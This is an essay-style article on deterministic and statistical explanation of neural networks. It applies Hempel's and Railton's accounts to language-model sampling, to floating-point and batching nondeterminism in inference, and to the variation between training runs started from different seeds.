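# Deterministic and statistical explanation of neural networks

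## What is being explained, and the two kinds of explanation

Deterministic and statistical explanations are two ways to explain why something happened. A deterministic explanation derives the event from exact facts about what came before. Given those facts, nothing else could have happened. A statistical explanation assigns the event a probability and cites the conditions that gave it that probability. Philosophers of science worked out the difference in the mid-twentieth century, often using planets, thermometers and hospital patients as examples.

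Neural networks, the programs behind most present-day artificial intelligence, fit neither pattern neatly. A trained network computes a fixed mathematical function. But its training starts from random numbers, the software around it often picks words at random, and many questions about it concern how often something happens. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls the study of networks a strange science for a related reason. Researchers can read every number inside a network and repeat an experiment on it exactly, but they still have to study it as naturalists study a complex system they do not understand.

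### Networks, training and sampling

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, describe a neural network as a web of small computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers of its own, called weights, and puts out a single number. The units stand in layers, and each layer's output becomes the next layer's input. In the notation of *Neural Networks* (2026), a set of lecture notes, a network with $L$ layers turns an input $x$ into an output $\hat{y}$ by nesting one function inside another:

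$$\hat{y} = f^{[L]}(f^{[L-1]}(\cdots f^{[1]}(x)\cdots))$$

A forward pass is one trip through this chain, from input to output, with the weights held fixed. Two networks with the same layout differ only in their weights and their biases, which are a smaller set of added constants. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of these numbers.

A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next word. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.) Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The training program feeds the network real text, compares its prediction at each point with the word that comes next, and adjusts the weights to make that word a little more probable. It does this over billions of words. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights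 to make the network better at following instructions or to bring its answers closer to what people prefer. After training, the weights no longer change.

Chance, or something that looks like it, affects training in at least two ways, through the starting weights and the order of the training text. In *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of language models that researchers trained repeatedly to see how much the results vary, a single number, the seed, determines both. A program uses the seed to compute pseudo-random numbers, which look random but follow from the seed by a fixed rule. Changing only the seed produces a network with different weights.

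A second random step comes after training, when someone uses the model. The forward pass does not yield probabilities straight away. It yields a raw score $z_i$ for each word $i$ in the vocabulary, and the scores can be negative. A formula called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Another piece of software, the decoder, then chooses a word. It can always take the most probable one, which involves no randomness, or it can sample. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a simple way to sample. The decoder lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so that each word occupies a stretch as long as its probability. It draws a pseudo-random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and prints the word whose stretch contains $u$. Then it appends that word to the text, the network makes another forward pass, and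 the process repeats until the answer is complete.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "model" for the network, which only returns probabilities, and "system" for the software that contains the network and adds a method for choosing what to print. The forward pass returns the same scores if the weights, input and numerical conditions are the same, although commercial services often fail to hold the numerical conditions fixed.

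### Three things one might want explained

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, introduced a pair of terms that philosophers still use. Someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops for a moment before it rises. That it does so is the explanandum, the fact to be explained. The explanans consists of the statements that do the explaining: the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury, it went into hot water, the heat reaches the glass first, and glass and mercury expand at such and such rates. (Hempel and Oppenheim applied "explanandum" to the sentence that describes the fact. Hempel later let it stand for the fact as well, which is more convenient.)

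They also pointed out that an explanandum need not be a single event. We can ask why a particular oar looks bent in the water, but also why light obeys the law of refraction. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, applies this point to machine learning, where people ask about one prediction, a model's accuracy across many cases, and the behaviour of the training procedure, often switching between them without saying so. For language models, it helps to distinguish three kinds of fact.

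One thing to explain is a single output. For example, a user wants to know why a program printed a certain word at a certain moment. There is nothing to count, since the event happened only once.

Another thing to explain is a rate of outputs, such as the program giving a wrong answer to the same question in 150 of 1,000 runs, or answering 90% of a set of geography questions correctly. Changing any one of those answers would barely change the rate. Räz notes that the usual measure of a network's success, its accuracy on examples not used in training, is a statistical property of this kind. The much-discussed question of why large networks do so well on new examples is then statistical in two ways, because accuracy is itself a rate and the question concerns how often networks in general have high accuracy.

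The remaining kind is a fact about how training turns out. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights and biases, with ten seeds at each size. One test was simple copying. The network sees a string that ends in 9, then the same string without its last number, and has to supply the 9. At the smaller sizes, some networks never learned to do this, while at 160 million and 410 million all ten networks learned it. The networks that learned it did so at different points in training.

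These results raise two questions that are easy to confuse: why this particular network learned to copy when it did, and why larger networks learn to copy more often. Baherwani and colleagues answer the first by identifying what changed inside the network. The ability appeared abruptly when the network acquired certain attention patterns, which are consistent tendencies to draw on particular earlier words. When they transplanted those patterns into a copy of the network saved shortly before that moment, the copy gained most of the ability. The second question is about the whole collection of seeds, so examining the inside of one network cannot answer it.

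Training many networks instead of one sometimes changes what there is to explain. Researchers have long reported that certain abilities appear suddenly once networks reach a certain size, and they have looked for something special about that size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of seeds to do addition, then tested them on longer problems than any they had trained on. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that had more or less learned the task and those that had not. As size increased, the share of successful seeds mostly grew gradually, but the most common result jumped. Researchers normally train one network per size because training is expensive, so they tend to see the jump and miss the gradual change. Zhao and colleagues also found real thresholds, sizes below which no seed succeeded,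 but these were well below the sizes at which most seeds did. Repeating the full training of larger language models was too expensive, so they imitated separate runs by scrambling the last part of an existing network and training it again.

Räz classifies explanations by what they explain (the explanandum) and by what they explain it with (the explanans). One can explain the same output from the trained network alone, or from the network together with the training procedure that produced it. Someone who knows the weights but not the training history can give only the first kind of explanation.

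### Two kinds of explanation, and one wrong answer

Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, distinguished two kinds of explanation, deductive and inductive. A deductive explanation shows that what is being explained follows logically from true statements, at least one of them a general law. An inductive explanation uses a statistical law and the facts of the case to show how probable it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives a standard example of each. We can deduce where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. John Jones took penicillin for a streptococcus infection, and most people who do so recover, which makes his recovery probable but does not entail it.

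A hypothetical example shows how the two differ for a language model. A user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model can choose among only three words, and the forward pass gives them scores of $\ln 16$, $\ln 3$ and 0. Softmax raises $e$ to each score, giving 16, 3 and 1, then divides each result by their total, 20.

| Word | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability | Stretch of the line |
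|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$ | 16 | 0.80 | 0 to 0.80 |
| Sydney | $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ | 3 | 0.15 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 to 1 |

The decoder draws $u = 0.87$. That number falls between 0.80 and 0.95, so the program prints "Sydney". Why?

One answer is that the program printed "Sydney" because of its weights and $u$. The weights and the question fix the scores, the scores fix the three stretches, and 0.87 lies in the stretch for "Sydney". Given all that, the program could not have printed anything else. Another answer is that it printed "Sydney" because it does so 15% of the time when someone asks this question. Both answers are true, and a user might reasonably accept either, but a few small changes to the case show that they are different.

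If the decoder had drawn 0.40, the program would have printed "Canberra", and an explanation from the weights and $u$ would have to change too. The 15% would stay the same because it applies equally to the run that went wrong and the correct run before it. It therefore does not identify what was different about the run that went wrong.

If the programmer had listed Sydney before Canberra, Sydney's range would have run from 0 to 0.15 and Canberra's from 0.15 to 0.95. The same draw of 0.87 would then have produced the right answer, even though the probabilities were unchanged. The deduction therefore depends on the order of the list, a detail that hardly anyone puzzled by the mistake cares about and that the statistical answer leaves out.

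Many decoders divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, and changing this number also affects both answers. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. In the example the temperature is 1, and a draw of 0.87 produces "Sydney". At a temperature of 2 the probabilities become roughly 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, and the same draw produces "Melbourne". At 0.5 Canberra's probability rises to about 0.96, and the draw produces "Canberra". The city produced by a draw of 0.87 therefore depends on which city's stretch contains that number.

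Hydari and Iqbal write the choice of words in both ways. While the state of the random-number generator is left open, the output is a sample from a distribution. Once that state is fixed too, along with the weights, the input, the decoding procedure and the numerical conditions, the output is a function of those things. In a simplified notation, with $p$ for the list of probabilities and $D$ for the decoder's rule:

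$$\text{word} \sim p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{word} = D(p, u)$$

The two lines describe the same step in the same program.

The two answers may conflict even though they seem to explain different things, with the weights and $u$ explaining the single output and the 15% belonging with the rate. The 0.15 itself needs an explanation, and we can give one by deducing it from the weights, without $u$. The figure also depends on which network training happened to produce. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word probabilities of models that differed only in their seeds, and found that those of the smaller models diverged during training and did not converge again. Another seed might well have given Sydney 0.05 or 0.30. People also cite figures like 15% to explain single outputs, much as they cite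 the recovery rate to explain why Jones got better. Whether they are entitled to do so depends on three questions.

- Does an indeterministic system require a statistical explanation? If the decoder took $u$ from a radioactive source instead of a formula, no earlier fact would settle which word came out, but it does not follow straight away that a probability is the only thing left to explain it with.
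- Can a deterministic system have a statistical explanation? With an ordinary generator $u$ follows from the seed, and a full account of the run has no gap for a probability to fill.
- What makes a single case a member of a statistical population? The 15% comes from counting runs of one question on one network with a fresh draw each time. Count only the runs in which $u$ falls between 0.80 and 0.95, and the program prints "Sydney" every time.

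## Where a neural network is deterministic and where it is not

A language model is mostly deterministic, even though it will often give different answers to the same question. The answers vary for different reasons at different stages of the process, so explaining this requires an exact definition of determinism and a separate look at each stage.

### Determined, predictable and known

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, calls a system deterministic if its state at any one instant is physically compatible with only one state at every other instant. All other systems are indeterministic. An indeterministic system is lawfully so if a complete description of its state at one instant, together with all the true laws, entails a probability for each state it might be in later. Railton's example is a uranium nucleus, whose present state doesn't determine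 whether it will decay in the next hour but does, given the laws of quantum theory, determine the probability that it will.

"Each other instant" includes earlier instants, so the definition also requires a state to determine the states before it. Computer programs generally don't meet this requirement. A program that has just stored an 8 may have computed it from 4 + 4 or from 5 + 3. Whether an output could have been different depends only on whether earlier states determine later ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* also allows a definition that covers only later times.

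The word "complete" matters more, because a system can look indeterministic when its description leaves out something that affects it. The same encyclopedia entry describes a woman, Mary, who stays outside a little longer because a bright blue star catches her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not determine that she would, because the starlight was still outside the solar system.

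Determinism is also different from predictability, although the philosopher Karl Popper defined determinism in terms of predictability. *Causal Determinism* holds that determinism has no logical connection to prediction by people. Suppes (1993), in *The Transcendental Character of Determinism*, gives examples from computing, where measurement error plays no part. One is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds, and 0 otherwise: (1) its left neighbour is 1; (2) the cell itself, its right neighbour, or both are 1. From a single 1 the rule produces 111, then 11001, then 1101111. The rule is fully deterministic, yet it generates sequences that pass many tests for randomness.

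Even a perfect method of prediction requires knowing the starting state. Another of Suppes's examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part of the result. Any error in the starting number doubles at each step, so an error of one in a million covers the entire range after twenty steps. Conversely, anyone can safely predict that about half of a million fair coin tosses will land heads, even if each toss is pure chance.

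When a system's output varies, the variation may come from physical chance, from a cause that nobody recorded, or from a pseudo-random number. The output alone won't show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* explains that chance belongs to the process that produces an outcome. A coin that lands heads after a toss looks the same as one that someone places heads up. The entry's best candidates for physical chance are quantum events. For example, certain measurements of a particle's spin have two possible results, each with a probability of 0.5, and on the orthodox view no hidden fact about the particle determines which one occurs.

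Railton illustrates the difficulty with infectious mononucleosis, which causes swollen glands in 99% of cases. The exceptions might come from a process that fails at random 1% of the time, or from some unknown condition that 1% of patients have from the start. Counting patients cannot show which is true, but researchers could find out by identifying the suspected condition, holding it fixed and checking whether the variation stops. This is much easier to do with a computer than with a patient.

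### The function on paper

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call experiments on networks perfectly reproducible. They are right about the mathematics of the forward pass, which allows only one correct answer, so there is no variation to classify at this stage. Strictly, Railton's definition applies only to a machine that computes the function, because a function has no earlier and later states.

The formulas for a neural network do not specify the order in which to add a list of numbers, because the order does not affect the sum in ordinary arithmetic. On a computer, however, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result.

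### The function on a chip

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits. There, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because the format has no room for the rest of 1253.4. Suppose we use this format to add 1230, 4 and 4, rounding to the nearest number it can hold:

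$$(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 1230 + (4 + 4) = 1240$$

On the left, each 4 is too small to change the rounded total. On the right, the two 4s are added first, and their sum, 8, is just large enough to change it. Real formats keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

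Researchers disagree about what could make the order of the many sums in a forward pass change from one run to the next. A popular explanation, given in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), is that a graphics processor does many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, because the forward pass of a language model normally contains no atomic adds, the operations that combine results in order of arrival. In the lab's short test, a graphics processor multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, and every result is identical to the last bit.

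According to the lab, the order of addition changes because a server processes many users' requests together, in batches of varying size. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep every part of the processor busy, so each part can do whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some parts would be idle, so the software may split a long sum into pieces, compute them on different parts, and then add the subtotals. This changes the order of addition, as grouping the two 4s did above. The last digits of a user's scores can therefore depend on how busy the service is, even though other people's words aren't used to calculate those scores.

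To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the language model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the most probable token. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The 992 must have diverged from one another later, because the other 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions. When the lab replaced the server's routines with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

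That last result is strong evidence that the variation had an unrecorded cause. If the chip had been adding physical noise to the scores, fixing the order of addition would not have removed the variation.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested the same idea on a much smaller model. They ran each text alone twice, as a control, and then in a batch of 32. The most probable word was the same in both solo runs for all 32,640 predictions. Batching changed it in 62 predictions (0.19%), and each time the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. When numbers were stored in 32 bits instead of 16, batching never changed the most probable word.

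They also found that the disturbance follows rules. With 512-token texts, it disappeared at every batch size they tried. With 384-token texts, it affected over half of the predictions in batches of 8 and 16, but none in batches of 32. They conclude that the disturbance is better understood as a few alternative paths through the arithmetic than as noise, although a user cannot control which path a request takes.

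Even if only 0.19% of predictions change, one changed word can alter the rest of an answer, because each word becomes part of the input for the next. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature zero, those runs print different words, and their text may stay different from then on.

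To measure how much this affects test scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under twelve set-ups, which differed in the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size. They found the most variation in a model that reasons at length before answering, on the mathematics competition AIME. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points, or about three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was 1.04 points. The variation on AIME disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. These results show that rounding causes the variation, but they do not settle the dispute about parallel processing, because the set-ups varied several things at once.

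Load alone is enough to change final answers. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, took SGLang, a program that many services use to run language models, and changed nothing except how busy it was. It gave a different answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They write the output of such a system as a function. In a shortened notation, with $x$ for the prompt, $s$ for the seed, $M$ for the model, $D$ for the hardware and software, and $B$ for the state of the batch:

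$$y = F(x, s, M, D, B)$$

The user knows $x$ and perhaps $s$. The operator knows $M$ and $D$. Usually nobody writes down $B$.

Such a server is deterministic in Railton's sense, because only one output can follow from everything in the brackets. Engineers often mean something stricter. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls a system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state, on the same model and set-up, always get exactly the same scores and words up to the end of the shorter answer. This requires that $B$ make no difference. An ordinary server fails this test, and its user is in the position of someone trying to predict Mary's evening from the state of the solar system.

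Other people's requests to the server belong with the unrecorded causes, even if they arrive by chance, because the operator could log them, and once they are given, the arithmetic has only one result. Whether human behaviour involves physical chance is a separate question.

Operators put up with the variation because removing it slows their systems. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang's deterministic mode. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs determinism can force its whole batch through the slower routines, which in one test cut the server's output by 56%. The slowdown is getting smaller. Xin and colleagues tuned their system to each workload and needed only 1.04 to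 1.17 times the usual time per token.

Some of these deterministic modes are not fully deterministic. Qin and colleagues tested them by varying the batch, how the server divided up the prompt, and whether it reused earlier work. On Llama 3.1 8B, most of the modes passed every test. On Gemma 3 4B, all four modes they tried failed some comparisons of every type, and one matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. The test is strict, since a difference in the last bit of any score counts as a failure even if the printed word stays the same.

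### Sampling

Above temperature zero, the decoder adds a source of variation on purpose. With $T$ for the temperature, the softmax formula becomes:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In the example of Australia's capital, the scores were $\ln 16$ for Canberra, $\ln 3$ for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing by $T$ doubles each score, which squares the exponentials 16, 3 and 1 to give 256, 9 and 1. These total 266, so Canberra gets a probability of 0.962, Sydney 0.034 and Melbourne 0.004. At a temperature of 0.1, Sydney's probability is only about 5 in 100 million. The formula can't be used at a temperature of zero because it would divide by zero, so programs choose the word with the highest score instead.

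Temperature only changes the lengths of the stretches on the line, though people often speak of it as the randomness itself. The variation from run to run comes from $u$. In ordinary software $u$ is a pseudo-random number, and the generator that computes it is related to the row of cells that Suppes describes. SGLang lets users attach a seed to a request, and LMSYS offers this as a way to get repeatable answers at temperatures above zero.

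However, fixing the seed alone does not guarantee the same output. Suppose rounding moves the boundary between Canberra and Sydney from 0.80000 to 0.79998. A draw of 0.87 still gives "Sydney", but a draw of 0.79999 now gives "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". Repeating a run reliably requires fixing both the seed and the order of addition. Xin and colleagues did this with models of up to 70 billion weights and biases, and their seeded runs repeated bit for bit even when the batches changed.

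If the user supplies no seed, the program gets one elsewhere and may not record it. The random numbers that make runs differ are still computed from the seed by rule, but without a record nobody can tell afterwards what the seed was.

### Training

Training with a different seed gives a different network, and even reusing a seed does not guarantee the same result. The popular explanation, parallel processing, is partly correct for training.

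After each forward pass, training makes a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used set of routines for one part of the network, uses atomic adds. The processor adds numbers in the order they arrive, which can differ between two runs with identical inputs. Another version avoids this but requires 40% more arithmetic. The rounding error from one step goes into the weights for the next, and training has a very large number of steps. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists atomic operations among the sources of variation in running finished models too, so the lab's claim that the forward pass needs none may not hold for all software.

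Batches also cause problems in reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers and the training program rewards the good ones. Usually one piece of software writes the answers and another recalculates their probabilities to adjust the weights. The two add numbers in different orders, and Xin and colleagues found that the recalculated probabilities matched the originals exactly for only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens.

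Thinking Machines Lab compared three training runs to see whether such small mismatches matter. The reward collapsed partway through the first run, which made no allowance for the mismatch. Training went smoothly in the second, which applied a statistical correction, and in the third, where the two pieces of software gave bit-for-bit identical results. Three runs are too few to tell how often the collapse would happen, but Xin and colleagues also report that training collapsed with the standard software and stayed stable with theirs.

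Training runs vary partly because of pseudo-random numbers generated from the seed and partly because of hardware timing, which is not recorded. Recording the timing would be far harder than recording a batch, since it would mean logging which part of a chip finished first at every atomic add. Engineers find it easier to force the additions into a fixed order.

### Where physical chance comes in

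The clearest exception is a program that takes its random numbers from a physical device. An IGI Global glossary for a chapter on generative art gives nuclear decay as an example of a process that such devices use. If a decoder got every $u$ from decaying atoms, each word it sampled would depend on physical chance. If the device supplied only the seed, chance would determine the seed and everything after it would be deterministic.

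A physical source of random numbers does not necessarily involve physical chance. RANDOM.ORG, which calls itself a *True Random Number Service*, describes a generator that took its numbers from pictures of lava lamps, and mentions that the internet company Cloudflare uses an array of such lamps for encryption. Nobody can predict how the blobs in a lava lamp will move, but their movement may just depend on a starting state that nobody could measure finely enough, as in the doubling rule. "True" random numbers in this commercial sense are those not produced by a rule in the computer, and they may still have unrecorded causes.

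A stricter objection is that no real computer is perfectly deterministic, because chips are made of atoms and atoms obey quantum laws. Railton makes a similar point about a light that goes out when someone opens the circuit. It could have kept glowing if enough nearby atoms had decayed at the right moment and their electrons had powered it. By the same reasoning, a chip has a tiny probability of getting a sum wrong, and physical chance may affect which part of a processor finishes first.

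This is correct, but it accounts for very little of the variation that users see. Qin and colleagues built a system that fixes the order of every relevant sum, with machine-checked proofs that batching and reuse of earlier work leave the scores unchanged. It passed all 5,488 of their bit-for-bit comparisons on seven models.

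## Explaining an output by deducing it from the weights

One of the two answers to the question about "Sydney" works like a proof. Anyone who starts from the weights, the question and the draw of 0.87 and follows the program's rules will arrive at "Sydney". But many valid arguments explain nothing, so this alone doesn't make the answer an explanation.

### Hempel's model

Hempel introduces his model with a glass jar whose metal lid is stuck. Someone puts it in hot water for a short while, and the lid comes off easily. The usual explanation is that metal expands more than glass for the same rise in temperature, and that the lid is briefly hotter than the glass under it. Written out as an argument, this has general laws $L$ about heat and expansion, statements $C$ about this particular jar, and a conclusion $E$ that the lid came loose:

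$$\frac{L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_r \qquad C_1, C_2, \ldots, C_k}{E}$$

Hempel called an explanation of this form deductive-nomological ("nomological" comes from the Greek word for law). It has to meet three conditions. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include at least one general law without which the argument would be invalid. And the premises must be true. An argument that meets every condition except truth is a potential explanation, the kind scientists have in mind when they ask whether an untested theory would explain a puzzling result. Hempel also separates the truth of an explanation from the evidence for it, since the evidence can change over time without changing whether the explanation is true.

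The "Sydney" case fits the schema if the program's rules take the place of laws.

- $L_1$: The program gives each word $i$ the probability $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.
- $L_2$: It lays these probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, in the order of its word list, and prints the word whose stretch contains $u$.
- $C_1$: The scores were $\ln 16$ for Canberra, $\ln 3$ for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne.
- $C_2$: The list had the cities in that order.
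- $C_3$: The draw was $u = 0.87$.

By $L_1$ and $C_1$, the probabilities are 16/20, 3/20 and 1/20. By $L_2$ and $C_2$, the stretch for Sydney runs from 0.80 to 0.95. By $C_3$, the draw lies inside it, so the program printed "Sydney".

The scores and the draw are premises of this argument, but they can themselves be deduced. The scores follow from the weights, the text of the question and the rules for each layer, and $u$ follows from the seed and the generator's formula. For a large model, the longer argument has hundreds of billions of premises. It is still valid, and the rules are still necessary, since nothing follows about what the program prints without $L_2$. It remains doubtful whether anything in the argument deserves to be called a law.

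### A network that reads mammograms

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that Hempel's model applies to real networks as it does to anything else in science. Their example is a system from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital that judges breast density, a risk factor for cancer. It is a ResNet-18, a common type of image classifier with 18 layers. Its makers had 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, and used 41,479 for training and 8,977 for testing. In testing, the network agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time when choosing among four categories of tissue, and 87% of the time when choosing only between dense and not dense. In later use at the hospital, the figures were 90% and 94%.

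To explain why the network put an image in a particular category, Erasmus and colleagues would list the numbers that represent the image, all the weights, and the connections between the units. They would add the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable category. Their premises also include the output value, which is a slip, because the conclusion then follows without the weights. To explain the agreement rates, they instead use Hempel's statistical model.

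Erasmus and colleagues argue that adding complexity to an explanation never makes the phenomenon less explainable. They therefore reject the claim, common among engineers, that networks become less explainable as they become more accurate because accuracy requires complexity. Suppose a steel ball rolls towards a magnet, and someone explains this by the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals. A physicist could replace that law with several more detailed ones about forces and motion, and add the friction of the table and the distance to the magnet. The new explanation is harder to understand, but one can still deduce the ball's movement from the laws and facts.

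They hold that complexity reduces understanding. They follow a common position in philosophy that understanding something requires an explanation of it and some further condition, usually a relation between the explanation and the person who has it. A person can therefore explain something without understanding it. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people understand better.

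Their logic is sound, since adding true premises to a valid argument cannot make it invalid. But if a short deduction fails to explain an output, a longer one of the same kind also fails, so the thesis about complexity cannot show that weights explain anything.

### Whether weights are laws

Railton suggests counting a universal truth as a law if we can derive it from our theory without appealing to particular facts. "All Neanderthals live during the late Pleistocene" fails this test, because deriving it requires facts about what happened to live when. He would call it a local law at best. He admits that the test is rough. It leaves open what counts as theory and how to recognise a particular fact, and it doesn't separate laws of nature from laws of logic.

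The test is rough, but it clearly rules out weights as laws. It is a particular fact that one connection in one network has a weight of 0.37, and so is a list of a billion such weights. Páez makes this objection in *Axe the X in XAI* to Erasmus and colleagues, who include the weights in their lawlike premises. He cites a later work in which Hempel denies that a finite list of statements about single cases can be a law. Páez argues that a trained network is custom-built for one purpose, and that describing it just means describing its weights and biases one by one.

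The best answer is to move the weights from the general premises to the particular facts, where the scores were in $C_1$. The mass of Mars helps to explain the planet's orbit without being a law, and the weights can help to explain an output in the same way. The general premises are then the rules for computing each layer, the softmax formula and the decoder's procedure, which hold for every network of the same design, whatever its weights.

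Páez also goes too far when he denies that a trained network has anything general about it. Its weights determine an output for every possible input, including inputs that nobody will ever try. He makes this point earlier in the same chapter, where he likens a model to a law of nature because it allows infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. The statement "This network returns $f(x)$ for every $x$" is therefore more than a summary of past cases. Like Railton's sentence about Neanderthals, it is general but true only because of particular facts.

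Páez also objects that no single lawlike statement can connect the features of an input to the output. Each input to a linear system has a separate effect, whereas in a neural network the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others, and this happens again at every layer. He is right about networks, but Hempel expressly allowed an explanation to use any number of laws, and he did not require anyone to be able to say in plain words what each premise contributes. Páez's point is about how hard the deduction is to understand, and Erasmus and colleagues concede that it is hard.

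### A theorem and an event

Moving the weights creates a new difficulty, because the rules that remain look like mathematics. For example, softmax turns $\ln 16$, $\ln 3$ and 0 into 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which is a fact of arithmetic and not a law of nature. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that a machine-learning system is an abstract object, a specification that many different computers can carry out, and that strictly speaking nothing inside it causes anything. On this view, "the output for these weights and this draw is Sydney" is a necessary truth like 2 + 2 = 4. If that is all there is to explain, the deduction neither contains nor needs a law of nature, so it fails Hempel's second condition.

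The user, though, asked about a word on a screen, and no theorem entails that a screen displays anything. The deduction also needs the premise that the computer carries out the specified steps. Buijsman himself says that a particular installation gives the same answers as the abstract system only if the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. Whether the computer carries out the steps is a physical question, which the laws of electronics help to answer. The full deduction therefore has a mathematical part, which gives the value of the function, and a physical part, which connects that value to an event. Hempel's model applies to this full deduction. The mathematical part alone is a calculation, which may explain why the function has that value but cannot explain why anything happened.

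Erasmus and colleagues take the hardware for granted until something suggests that it affects the result. Often it does not, but when a random draw falls very close to the boundary between two words, rounding, which depends on the order of addition, can determine which word the program prints. A deduction that leaves out that order may then reach a false conclusion.

Another problem is that the same equation can support deductions in both directions. Philosophers usually illustrate this with a flagpole. One can deduce the length of its shadow from its height and the angle of the sun, or deduce its height from the length of the shadow and the same angle. Both arguments satisfy Hempel's conditions, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

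The same thing happens with softmax. Suppose someone knows that Sydney's probability is 0.15 and that the other two exponentials are 16 and 1. Writing $s$ for Sydney's exponential:

$$\frac{s}{17 + s} = 0.15 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 3$$

Sydney's score must therefore be $\ln 3$. The deduction is valid, but the probability does not explain the score. Buijsman solves this by looking at the order in which a computer carries out the steps. A program must compute the scores before the probabilities, so changing a score in the middle of a run changes the probabilities, but overwriting a probability does not change the scores. He accepts that this solution has limits. For instance, one theorem shows that a system usually cannot satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once. The theorem can explain why engineers keep having to trade one definition off against another, but it does not involve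 steps carried out in order.

### Spells and barometers

Hempel's conditions also allow arguments with irrelevant premises. If someone hexes a spoonful of salt and it dissolves when stirred into water, one could argue that all hexed salt dissolves in water, and this salt was hexed and put in water, so it dissolved. The premises are true (if hexing salt just means saying a spell over it), and the argument is valid and needs its law to be valid, even though the spell had no effect on whether the salt dissolved.

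Erasmus and colleagues reply that adding remarks about hexing to a proper explanation makes it a worse explanation but still an explanation, and that "all and only hexed salt dissolves" explains nothing because it is false. Neither reply applies to the original example. "All hexed salt dissolves" is true, and it is the only law in the argument, so there is no proper explanation to which the hexing was added.

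They also maintain that an accurate network's complexity is not irrelevant in the way a spell is. This is only partly true. In the "Sydney" case, Melbourne's score was 0, but with a draw of 0.87 any score below about 1.04 would have led to the same word. The exact score is a premise of the deduction but makes no difference to the conclusion. In a real network, any weight that the forward pass multiplies by zero could have had a different value without changing the output.

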